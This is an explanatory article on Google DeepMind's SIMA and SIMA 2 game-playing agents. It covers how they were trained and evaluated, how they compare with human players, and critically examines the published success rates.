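# SIMA and SIMA 2: Google DeepMind's instruction-following agents for 3D video games

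## The first SIMA, 2024: its aim, training and results

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a Google DeepMind research system that carries out plain-language instructions in 3D video games. It is an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in an environment. When a user types an instruction such as "climb the ladder", SIMA presses keys and moves the mouse to make its character climb, working only from the picture on the screen. DeepMind presented the first version in March 2024, in *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), and now calls it SIMA 1. SIMA 2, which has one of Google's Gemini models at its core, followed in November 2025. Nearly all the published figures for both agents come from DeepMind's own tests.

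### From high scores to instructions

DeepMind trained each of its earlier game-playing systems to maximize a measure of success, such as score or wins. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks on seven Atari games from the raw screen image. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The reward was the change in the game's score. They used the same training method for all seven games, but a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained their agent AlphaStar to win as many matches as possible at a single strategy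 game, StarCraft II. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players. AlphaStar received a list of the visible units and their attributes rather than the screen image a person sees, and it acted through commands specific to StarCraft.

SIMA 1 is meant to follow the user's latest instruction rather than maximise a score, even if the game sets a different objective. Big Think's *Why AI playing video games is a big deal* gives an example from Valheim, a Viking survival game. If the game's current objective is to collect ten pieces of lumber and the user asks for ten rocks, the agent should mine a boulder. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a DeepMind retrospective, describes this as a move from mastering games with a clear objective to acting in any game world the way a person would.

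*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on SIMA 1, sets out the goal of building an agent that can do anything a human can do in any simulated 3D environment. It presents SIMA 1 as initial progress towards that goal. Since SIMA 1 is still far from it, it makes sense to judge the agent by the narrower ability DeepMind tested, which is whether one agent can follow short instructions in several quite different games.

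### Screen in, keyboard and mouse out

SIMA 1 takes the image on the screen and a text instruction as input and produces keyboard and mouse actions. It has no access to the game's source code or internal state, such as where objects are or what a chest contains, and it receives no reward from the game. Unlike many research environments, commercial games keep running while the agent computes its next action, so the scene may have changed by the time the action arrives. DeepMind therefore trained the agent to predict actions offset in time from the image it receives, and kept the same offset during tests.

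These restrictions make any single game harder to learn, but they mean a new game needs no special engineering. Nearly every PC game has a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, whereas an agent built around AlphaStar's list of units would lack the input it needs in a game that doesn't provide one. Some controls also work similarly across games. Most games, for example, use the left mouse button to grab or interact with things. And because people play through the same interface, an agent can learn by copying them directly.

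Copying human play was also more practical than reinforcement learning, which often depends on running hundreds or thousands of instances of a game at once. DeepMind could not do this because each instance of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor.

### Learning from recorded play

Abi Raad and colleagues describe seven commercial games. Besides Valheim, these are No Man's Sky (space exploration), Satisfactory (factory building), Teardown (heists in a destructible world), Hydroneer (mining), Wobbly Life (odd jobs done by a floppy-limbed character) and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat and most quests involve wreaking havoc. The team left out games with extreme violence, among other precautions over content. It also used four research environments: Playhouse, a simulated house; ProcTHOR, which generates realistic rooms; WorldLab, which centres on simple physics; and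 the new Construction Lab, where agents build things from interlocking blocks.

DeepMind paid people to play the games and recorded the screen, key presses and mouse movements. It paired these recordings with instructions in two ways. In the first, a person played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to those actions. In the second, which the team calls "setter-solver", one person watched the game and gave instructions while another carried them out.

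When players label their free play afterwards, the label may not match what they were trying to do throughout the clip. Suppose a player walks towards a river for the view, notices copper on the bank and digs it up, then later labels the clip "mine the copper". An agent trained on the clip learns to associate those words with the first few seconds of walking, which had nothing to do with copper. In a setter-solver recording, the player acts in response to an instruction, so the link between language and behaviour is causally tighter, as the SIMA team explains in *SIMA 2* (2025). However, people do a wider and more natural range of things in free play.

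SIMA 1 learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the actions people took when they saw the same screen and instruction, rather than learn by trial and error. For each recorded moment, the network assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and training raises the probability of the one the person chose. Before training, the team filtered out low-quality recordings and adjusted the weight of each environment and data collection in the mix.

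Most of SIMA's training used instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete. Short tasks are easier to learn, and a user can give them in sequence, such as "go to the tree" and then "chop it down", which are useful in any game that has trees. But the user has to do the planning. Google DeepMind hoped future agents would handle instructions such as "Find resources and build a camp".

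### Inside the agent

SIMA 1 combines several networks, two of which were pretrained on large collections of images and video. SPARC was trained to match fine details of a picture with text, and Phenaki was trained to predict how a video continues. In early experiments the two had complementary benefits, so DeepMind kept both and trained them further on game footage.

Transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), trained from scratch, combine what SPARC and Phenaki extract from the screen with an encoding of the instruction. Another transformer adds a memory of earlier moments. A final network, the policy, uses the combined result to produce the next eight keyboard-and-mouse actions in one step. The agent was also trained to predict whether it had reached the goal.

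The instruction encoder learned language from the game annotations alone. The SIMA team later described this as a limitation, because SIMA 1 could follow instructions only within the vocabulary of the gameplay data. SIMA 1 also could not answer in words, since its only outputs were keys and mouse movements.

Once the agent was trained, DeepMind applied a correction called classifier-free guidance each time it acted. The problem it addresses is habit. A character holding an axe in front of a tree will usually chop, because that is what players usually do there, and a network that imitates players picks up the tendency whether or not anyone asked for wood. The correction runs the policy twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

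$$\pi_{CFG} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\big(\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ denotes the policy's raw scores for the possible actions (logits, which a standard formula converts into probabilities), the dot marks the missing instruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent uses its uncorrected scores.

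The following example uses invented numbers and reduces the keyboard and mouse to three actions. The character has an axe and is standing in front of a tree, the instruction is "turn left", and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Action | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Difference | Guided score | Probability before guidance | Probability after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the axe | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 42.6% | 16.5% |
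| Walk forward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Turn left | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | 2.4 | 31.6% | 67.0% |

The instruction moves the scores in the right direction, but swinging the axe is still the most likely action. Guidance adds the instruction's effect on the scores a second time, which makes turning left the most likely action by a wide margin. Walking forward keeps the same score because the instruction had no effect on it, and its probability falls only because the score for turning left has risen.

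DeepMind tested SIMA 1 without this guidance in Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab. The agent did noticeably worse, but still clearly beat one that had never received any language. So most of its responsiveness to instructions came from training, and guidance strengthened it.

### How DeepMind judged success

Judging whether an agent has followed an instruction is difficult. A commercial game tracks its own quests but doesn't record whether a player has made "a pile of rocks to mark this spot". It is easier to measure how well the agent predicts human actions in recordings it has not seen, but Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, this correlated weakly at best with actual performance. They therefore had to let the agent play, and they judged the outcome in three ways.

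In the research environments, software read the true state of the world. If the instruction was to lift the green cube, the software could check whether it had gone up. Many of these tasks contained distractors, and touching the wrong object meant immediate failure.

For No Man's Sky and Valheim, the team also used optical character recognition, software that reads text in an image. Both games display messages when a player collects something or opens certain menus, so if the word "raspberries" appears on screen, that is fairly good evidence that the agent has picked raspberries. This method is inexpensive and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it works only for events that trigger on-screen text.

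Human judges assessed the rest. Each had played the relevant game for at least 16 hours, and typically five judges rated each video. They were told to be strict and to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

The full test set had 1,485 tasks in seven environments: Playhouse, WorldLab, Construction Lab, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Each task pairs an instruction with a saved starting point. The March 2024 announcement also mentions "600 basic skills", a figure it does not explain and which is not the number of tests. DeepMind announced nine games, but the technical report lists only seven, leaving out Space Engineers and Eco. Only four commercial games have quantitative results.

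### Success rates, and a comparison with people

SIMA 1 did best in Playhouse and WorldLab, which are comparatively simple, and worse in the commercial games and in Construction Lab. In Goat Simulator 3 it completed about 40% of its tasks, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Combat, tool use and building were among the harder skills. Marino, a member of the team, hypothesizes in the slide presentation *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* that the agent struggles wherever a task needs precise control.

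A success rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are, so DeepMind gave an additional set of No Man's Sky tasks to people who had played the game for its data collection. The instructions ranged from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The same judges rated people and agents under the same rules, and nobody told them that some of the videos showed humans.

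The experienced players succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 1 34%, and an agent without language 11%.

The human success rate of 60% is lower than one would expect from people who knew the game. Some players failed for doing unnecessary things first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge the mining beam, and judges disagreed about the more ambiguous tasks, so a perfect score may have been out of reach for anyone. SIMA 1 looks better when measured against 60% rather than 100%, since it succeeded at a little over half the human rate. But strict judging may not lower human and agent scores equally, because a person who opens the wrong menu out of habit fails differently from an agent that cannot find the animal. The comparison therefore supports the claim that SIMA 1 was well short of experienced players on short tasks in one game, but not that it had 57% of human ability.

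The agent without language received no instructions but still succeeded about 11% of the time, simply by doing the sort of thing players do. DeepMind describes its behaviour as appropriate but aimless; it might gather resources when the task was to walk somewhere. Abi Raad and colleagues had tried to avoid tasks that an agent could guess from the screen. If the screen shows a knife, a carrot and a cutting board, for example, an agent hardly needs the instruction "cut the carrot". Across all seven environments, the agent without language did far worse than SIMA 1, so the tests did mostly measure instruction-following.

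### Whether skills carried over between games

DeepMind also tested the more ambitious claim that learning many games helps with each of them. It trained a specialist agent for each of the seven environments, using only that environment's gameplay data, and set each specialist's performance at 100%. SIMA 1, trained on everything except Hydroneer and Wobbly Life, did 67% better on average. It outperformed the specialists in all seven environments, and each difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

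The 67% is a relative gain, so going from 30% of tasks completed to 50% would count as roughly that much. SIMA 1 had the same SPARC and Phenaki components and the same training method as the specialists, plus experience of acting in other environments, so the gain is good evidence of transfer. It is weaker evidence of how good SIMA 1 was at any one game, because the comparison was with specialists limited by DeepMind's method and data, not with the best agent that could be built for a game such as Valheim. Some of the specialists were presumably not very good.

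Prior training on images and video also helped. Performance fell overall when DeepMind replaced SPARC and Phenaki with a vision network trained from scratch. The size of the effect varied widely, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the seven environments.

For the hardest test of generality, DeepMind trained further agents, each on all the environments but one, and tested each agent zero-shot in the environment left out, meaning without any training to act there. Judging by the chart in DeepMind's announcement, these agents reached roughly 90% of the specialists' performance on average, compared with about 30% for the agent without language.

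Zero-shot agents, which had never played the game they were tested on, came close to specialists trained only on that game, but the two were good at different things. The zero-shot agents could go down a hill or grab an object by its colour, which works much the same everywhere. The specialists did better on interactions peculiar to their game and worse on the common skills. The zero-shot average of close to 90% therefore partly reflects skills shared across games, and does not show that the agents had worked out nine-tenths of an unfamiliar one. They did especially well in WorldLab, which has a relatively large share of general tasks such as recognising colours and runs on the same engine as DeepMind's other in-house environments.

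Abi Raad and colleagues also point out a confound. The zero-shot agents used the same SPARC and Phenaki components as SIMA 1, and DeepMind had already trained those components further on footage from some of the environments. In some cases, part of the agent's visual system had therefore learned from images of the held-out game, although the agent had never acted in it. Some of the apparent transfer could have come from this familiarity with how the game looks.

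This problem does not affect Goat Simulator 3, because DeepMind used none of its footage to adjust the vision components. The zero-shot agent performed about as well as the specialist in that game, which shows that transfer did not depend on adjusting those components with the game's footage.

I would put more weight on this result if the specialist had been stronger. Goat Simulator 3 is the one game free of the visual confound, but DeepMind had relatively little data for it and had to stop the specialist's training early to prevent overfitting, which is learning the recordings so closely that it plays worse. The team did choose the best-performing stopping point, which favours the specialist, but it trained each comparison agent only once.

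The result would carry more weight with a stronger specialist to beat.

Press coverage overstated the results. In a Wired story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind's Latest AI Agent Learned To Play Goat Simulator 3*, Will Knight wrote that the program "can reliably perform tasks" in a game it encounters for the first time. But the agent failed more than half of its Goat Simulator 3 tasks even after training on the game. The experiments support the narrower claim that basic skills such as navigating and picking things up carried over between 3D games that share a viewpoint and a set of controls, while knowledge of a particular game's mechanics mostly did not.

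SIMA 1 also trained on only five commercial games and four research environments, all seen in first person or from over the character's shoulder. DeepMind assessed its play in Hydroneer and Wobbly Life only by looking at examples. Marino's slides end with a remark by the AI researcher Jim Fan that an agent able to master 10,000 simulated realities might well cope with the physical world as the next one.

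## SIMA 2, 2025: how a Gemini model was trained to act in games

SIMA 1 had a narrow vocabulary, could not answer in words, and could not take a picture as an instruction. For SIMA 2, DeepMind trained a single Gemini model, which already handled language and images well, to use a keyboard and mouse.

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family. Gemini models process text and images as one sequence of tokens, short units that each represent a piece of the input or output. SIMA 2 includes actions in the same sequence, so an instruction can contain a picture, and the agent's response can contain a sentence as well as a key press.

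### Actions written as text

SIMA 2 receives the latest game frame at 720p at regular intervals during play. It adds the frame to a history that also contains the user's messages and its earlier reasoning and replies. At each step, the model uses this history to determine whether to output actions, a message to the user, internal reasoning, or a combination of these. Like SIMA 1, it has no access to the game's internal state.

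The model writes its actions as text in a fixed format. A conventional program reads the text and turns it into commands for 96 keyboard keys, the mouse buttons and small mouse movements relative to the current position. Each output covers a short run of actions, so the model doesn't need a separate output for every key press. DeepMind could instead have given the model a special vocabulary of action tokens, but plain text probably had the advantage that Gemini could already write in a prescribed format and only had to learn what to put in it.

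According to its announcement of *SIMA 2*, DeepMind kept the agent's history short so that the agent could respond quickly, since a model needs more time to process a longer history. With a short history, the agent can lose track of what the user asked for several minutes ago. DeepMind later addressed this weakness with a second model.

### Imitation, then practice

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has finished its general training learns from examples of the desired output. Most of the examples were human gameplay, which DeepMind collected much as it had for SIMA 1. The team cut the recordings into "spans", each pairing one instruction with the frames and actions that followed. Like SIMA 1, SIMA 2 learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning, but it started from a far more knowledgeable model.

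DeepMind mixed the gameplay with ordinary Gemini training data unrelated to games. A network that trains only on a narrow new task tends to lose older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The risk was considerable because key presses are very different from the text and images on which Gemini first trained. The SIMA team calls the mixture crucial for preserving vision, dialogue and reasoning, but gives no results for an agent trained without it.

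Recordings of play also lack reasoning and conversation with a user. To add these, the team chose a relatively small number of good examples from all the training environments and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write reasoning and dialogue that matched the scene on screen and the player's actions. DeepMind calls the result bridge data because it connects language with action. Some examples show an agent correcting a mistake, following several instructions in turn or answering a question about the screen. Others include moments with no action, which teach the agent to stand still once it has finished.

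Gemini Pro wrote this reasoning afterwards, with access to the player's next moves. The reasoning is a plausible account of why someone might have acted that way, but the player may have had something else in mind. SIMA 2 therefore learned to produce explanations that fit its behaviour. The team published no comparison with the reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether the explanations also guide the behaviour.

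The last stage was reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had not used for SIMA 1. Each practice task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The team placed contractors in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest tasks. It also ran the checking functions over old recordings of human play and, wherever one detected a success, paired that goal with a saved state from nearby. It then discarded any task that a person could not complete within a time limit.

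The agent also earned rewards for correctly answering questions about screenshots, and some tasks carried extra rewards for following instructions closely. All this practice took place in the training environments, not in the games DeepMind had reserved for testing.

The case for using both imitation and reinforcement learning is that imitation can teach an agent how players usually carry out an instruction, while reinforcement learning rewards it for getting the result. The team published game results only for the finished agent, so it is unknown how much each stage added to SIMA 2's play.

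### One instruction, step by step

In one example from the *SIMA 2* technical report, a user types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." SIMA 2 receives the sentence and recent frames, which show a street with several houses. It writes a line of internal reasoning that links a ripe tomato to the red house down the street on the right. It then replies to the user and outputs its first keyboard and mouse actions. The program carries them out, the character moves, and a new frame enters the history. The cycle repeats until the character reaches the house.

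The line of reasoning restates an unusual request as an ordinary one. Gemini learned from its general training that ripe tomatoes are red, and from many examples of human gameplay how to walk to a visible object. Once "the red house on the right" is in the history, the model can base its next actions on words much closer to those in its gameplay data. This explanation is sensible, but one successful example cannot rule out that the model would have gone to the red house without the line of reasoning.

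Other demonstrations also draw on Gemini's general knowledge. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although its gameplay labels were all in English. It interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. When a user sketched a tree on the screen and asked for an object like it, the agent found a tree and chopped it down. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked over, read the on-screen text and reported that they were plants containing carbon. SIMA 2 can also ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

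DeepMind presents these abilities through selected examples and gives no success rates. The examples show what SIMA 2 can sometimes do, but not how often it would misread a sketch or a string of emoji.

### Gemini without the gameplay training

The SIMA team tested whether Gemini could play games without special training by giving unmodified models the team's automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after considerable work on prompts to get them to write actions in the right format. The team concluded that current large-scale pretraining on language and images does not produce competent action in 3D worlds, and that developers have to train for it explicitly.

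DeepMind's tests are strong evidence that general ability alone was not enough for the unmodified models it tested to act well in games. Pro had more general ability than Flash-Lite and still failed at more than nine tasks in ten. The cause of the failures is less clear. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and DeepMind does not state whether the game waited while the models produced their answers. A low score could reflect poor control of the character, slow responses or both.

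By late 2026, general-purpose models were doing much better in 3D worlds. The closest comparison is *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt parts of missions from the crime game GTA V in a simpler 3D engine. As in DeepMind's tests, models saw screenshots and responded with keyboard and mouse actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 66.4% of the tasks with text instructions. It completed 70.9% when the instruction appeared only in the first screenshot and software compressed its history during the task. People averaged 89.8%.

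Those totals include 47 tasks that involved aiming at targets in images from the game. On the 103 tasks in 3D scenes, the category scores for the better setup imply a total of about 68% for Astra and 89% for people. Astra completed every on-foot and indoor navigation task, but only 41% of the tasks that involved intercepting a moving target and 8% of those in the air.

These results cannot be compared directly with Gemini's 7.0%, because the tasks are different and Chen and colleagues paused the simulation whenever a model was thinking. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's completion of Portal, a commercial 3D puzzle game, which took about 24 hours according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game paused between moves, and the model received its character's position as well as screenshots.

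Pausing a game for a model can greatly increase its success rate. In *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one setup using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 84.1% of attempts at a collection of browser games when the games paused for it, but in only 42.9% when they kept running.

Robot tests are less similar to SIMA's. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs to move the robot. Before the scored attempts, it had five practice attempts at each task and could keep its notes and code from them. The Gemini models in DeepMind's test had to choose keys and mouse movements and had no comparable practice. Performance also varied greatly by task. Every model Artificial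 Analysis tested could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Newer Google DeepMind models have also played Minecraft by writing code instead of using a keyboard and mouse. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) had four agents play until they defeated the final dragon, which took a little over 27 hours. The agents wrote 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, a library for controlling Minecraft characters. This task was much longer than any in the SIMA tests, but it did not involve the fine keyboard and mouse control that SIMA 2's gameplay training was meant to teach.

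Together, the newer results show that DeepMind's conclusion no longer holds in its broad form. A general-purpose model can now do a good deal in 3D worlds without SIMA-style training on gameplay, at least if the world waits for the model to act or the model can act through code. The results don't show that this ability comes from pretraining alone, since companies train such models further before releasing them. None of the tests used DeepMind's tasks, so it is still unknown whether a 2026 model could match SIMA 2 on those tasks in real time.

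### What the training cost

Gameplay training might also have damaged the abilities that made Gemini useful. The SIMA team checked for this with three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students; and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The figures are changes in score relative to the same Gemini model without SIMA training.

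| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | −16.3% | −19.5% |

DeepMind describes the losses as minor and says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further decline. The average supports the second claim, as the mean loss was about 15% after the first stage and 14% after the second. But between the two stages, the loss shrank in mathematics, grew slightly in science, and doubled in programming. Without the underlying scores or any measure of chance variation, it is hard to tell which of these changes are real.

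"Minor" is harder to accept, because losing almost a fifth of a science score is a substantial drop. The relative figure also understates the loss, since guessing alone would get about a quarter of GPQA's four-option questions right. If the original model scored 65%, to take an invented figure, a relative loss of 19.5% would bring it down to about 52%. Its margin over guessing would then shrink from 40 percentage points to 27, a loss of nearly a third.

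The word makes more sense in light of earlier research, cited by the SIMA team, in which training on action data alone destroyed a model's ability to converse. SIMA 2 clearly kept that ability, and a game companion rarely needs competition mathematics. The benchmarks support the claim that most of Gemini's reasoning survived, but not the team's stronger conclusion that an agent can act fluently "without sacrificing the reasoning capabilities of its foundation", because SIMA 2 lost some of them.

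### A slower model giving the instructions

Flash-Lite was already weaker at reasoning than Gemini Pro before the gameplay training, but DeepMind chose it for speed because an agent in a running game has to respond before the scene changes. To improve reasoning without slowing the controls, the team placed Gemini Pro above SIMA 2 in a hierarchy. Pro periodically looks at the recent video and gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language, which SIMA 2 carries out with the keyboard and mouse. Pro also writes a summary of events and receives it at its next turn, so the pair can keep track of a task long after the early frames have dropped out of SIMA 2's history.

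Later experiments with other models show why this division is useful. Zhao and colleagues measured a median of about six seconds for each call to GPT-6.1 Sol. If each call yields only one action, a game character is idle most of the time and then reacts to an outdated image. They let the model write short programs that monitored the screen and kept playing between calls. This raised the success rate on browser games that ran without pausing to 80.0%, from 42.9% with one action per call. Their fast component is a program written during the game, whereas DeepMind's is a trained model, but in both systems the slow model no longer has to generate every key press.

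In a similar result from robotics, the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

DeepMind's main example is a diagram showing how to build a campfire. Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 had to read the diagram, break it into steps and remember which ones were complete. The agent said it needed wood and stone and went to collect them. It got out its hammer, opened the build menu, selected the campfire and placed it. In another demonstration, the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", and the two models did so through a series of later commands. They also played a guessing game in which the agent explored the scene and asked questions to work out which object the user had in mind.

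DeepMind gives no success rates for the pair and no matched trials of SIMA 2 alone, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The team expects newer Gemini models to improve the pair's performance. That seems plausible for planning and memory, but clearer instructions will not help much if SIMA 2 cannot carry out the required action, such as hitting a fleeing deer.

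## How well SIMA 2 plays familiar and unfamiliar games

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in environments that ranged from familiar to very different from its training. In the ten environments where the agent had trained, each test began from a saved game state that was absent from the training data, so the situation was new but the menus, maps and items were familiar. The agent had never trained on two other games, ASKA and Minecraft, so their graphics, menus and rules were new as well. The Gunk, a story-driven adventure game, and photorealistic scenes generated by the Genie 3 model differed most from the training environments. The evidence is strongest for the familiar environments and weakens as they become less familiar.

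### Harder tests than in 2024

The SIMA team judged success in the same three ways as in 2024, using the true game state, text on the screen or human judges. It added more games and many more tasks, often at least ten times as many for tests where software read the screen.

It also changed what counted as success. In 2024, the text-detection software recorded a success as soon as the right words appeared on screen, so an agent flicking through menus could pass by accident. In many of the 2025 tasks, the words had to stay on screen for several seconds. Some tasks also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. An agent that opens the map and then does something else has arguably followed the instruction "open the map", but a user who wants to give it a second instruction needs it to notice that it has finished the first.

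Some of SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 may come from the format of the tests. Many more tasks now came in chains, where the agent received each instruction only after completing the one before, and a single failure meant failing the whole chain. Chains lower a weak agent's scores more than a strong agent's. If one agent carries out 60% of single instructions and another 80%, and each step succeeds or fails independently, they would complete about 22% and 51% of three-step chains. The better agent's success rate would be a third higher on single instructions but more than twice as high on chains.

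Because of these changes, the new scores can't be compared with those from 2024. SIMA 1 averaged 31% on the new tests. This is close to its 34% in the 2024 comparison with people only by coincidence, because the 34% came from short tasks in No Man's Sky alone, under the old rules. DeepMind also added Space Engineers, a game about mining and building in space, to the training environments after SIMA 1. If the team tested the 2024 agent unchanged, its 31% average includes at least one game it had never trained on.

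SIMA 2 had a further advantage because its training matched the new rules more closely. It had learned to stand still after finishing and had practised against automatic checks that were probably much like those in the tests, which could have inflated its automatic scores. However, the *SIMA 2* report describes an improvement of about the same size on tasks rated by human judges, so learning to pass automatic checks cannot explain most of the gain.

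### Close to experienced players on short tasks

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports average success rates of 31% for SIMA 1, 65% for SIMA 2 and 71% for people. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's rate and closed 85% of the gap between SIMA 1 and people.

DeepMind tested people both with and without the agents' time limits, and people did better without the limits. SiliconANGLE gives only one human figure, 71%, and does not specify which test it comes from. If it comes from the timed test, SIMA 2 trails people playing without time limits by more than six percentage points.

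The people in this comparison had already played the games during DeepMind's data collection. They still often ran out of time because they were not paying attention at the start, the testing system lagged, or they could not work the controls quickly enough. They were also at a disadvantage in chained tasks, because they received all the instructions at once while the agent received them one by one. The team therefore treats the human score without time limits as an approximate upper bound. A SIMA 2 score close to the time-limited human score means that the agent nearly matches practised players at short, timed tasks.

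SIMA 2 came closest to human performance in interaction, such as using a workbench or talking to a character, and in object management, such as dropping a stone, buying a chair or licking a tyre. The gap was larger in resource gathering and combat. In combat, for example, hunting a deer in Valheim usually requires a player to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer bolts, catching it takes split-second decisions and some luck. People did much better at combat without the time limit, so the limit accounts for some of the difficulty. The team also attributes the difficulty to the precise control these tasks need.

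Resource gathering is harder to explain. Picking a berry takes no more dexterity than picking up a stone, but the player often has to find the bush first. SIMA 2 may have been poor at searching, a weakness the team observed in games that were new to the agent.

SIMA 2 improved on SIMA 1 in nearly every environment, especially in the commercial games, which have more cluttered scenes and more complicated menus than the research environments. These results don't measure whether the agent can play a game for hours. DeepMind said when announcing SIMA 2 that its remaining weaknesses include very long tasks and checking whether a goal has been reached.

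### ASKA and Minecraft

ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village and gives its inhabitants jobs. For Minecraft, the team used 50 tasks from MineDojo, a research benchmark. The tasks involve fighting, harvesting and crafting, and each has 15 starting configurations. Software scored the results in both games.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could generally do only the most basic things, such as opening the map or picking up an object beside it. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

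A type of task counts towards SIMA 2's 26 out of 50 even if the agent failed it from most of the starting configurations. Its average success rate could therefore be as high as 52% only if it succeeded every time at all 26. By the same reasoning, SIMA 1 averaged at most 4%. SIMA 2 led by more than 10 points, so its own average must be between 10% and 52%.

The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* gives higher figures for the new games, 45 to 75% for SIMA 2 and 15 to 30% for SIMA 1. The SIMA 1 figures cannot be right for Minecraft, where it failed at 48 of the 50 types of task.

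For example, both agents received the instruction "Find a campfire" in ASKA. SIMA 1 had learned about campfires in other games but failed to apply the concept to ASKA's graphics. SIMA 2 said it would look around, noticed something in the distance that might be a campfire, walked over and reported that it had found one. SIMA 2 could also use unfamiliar menus by reading the button labels. In Minecraft, it collected coal, cobblestone and logs, and fought zombies and skeletons.

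### People playing for the first time

An agent's score in a new game is hard to interpret without knowing how well human newcomers do, so DeepMind tested people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. It gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. Within two or three tasks, they had learned too much about how the game worked and where things were to still count as newcomers, so DeepMind used their first attempts as the closest comparison with the agent. On those attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

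The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability in new games is approaching that of a person playing them for the first time. It also warns against reading too much into a direct comparison, because people and agents failed for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while agents explored badly.

The small number of tasks is another reason for caution. The percentages match 3 successes out of 16 in Minecraft and 8 out of 25 in ASKA, as one attempt per task would give. If the team did test each task once, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 43% in Minecraft and from about 17% to 52% in ASKA. These intervals are too wide to establish whether SIMA 2 is a little worse than a newcomer, equal or better.

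People also tend to do worst on their first attempt. By the third task, a person has started to learn the game, whereas SIMA 2 needs further training before experience in one attempt improves later ones. Even if the two start at the same level, the person should soon outperform SIMA 2.

Moufarek and Bolton describe SIMA 2's play as "human-like". The success rates nearly support this description for short tasks in familiar games, but the different patterns of failure suggest that the agent does not approach an unfamiliar game as a person would.

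### How new the new games were

ASKA and Minecraft were "previously unseen", as DeepMind calls them, in the sense that SIMA 2 had not been trained to act in them. The Gemini model inside SIMA 2 may still have contained some knowledge of them.

The internet is full of Minecraft guides, screenshots and discussions, and the SIMA team chose the game partly to test how much the agent could rely on Gemini's existing knowledge of it. This makes the first-attempt comparison uneven, because the human newcomers had a sheet of instructions, while SIMA 2 used a model that had probably been trained on more text about Minecraft than any player reads.

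ASKA is a better test of novelty. It went on sale unfinished, in "early access", in June 2024, so there was much less time for material about it to reach Gemini's training data. The technical report doesn't give an end date for that data, so it is unclear how much Gemini had seen of the game. ASKA also resembles the training games. Like Valheim, it is a Viking survival game in which players gather materials, craft tools, build and fight, so an agent that has learned to chop wood in Valheim has a good start in ASKA. Minecraft's world of blocks looks less like the training games, but its activities are much the same.

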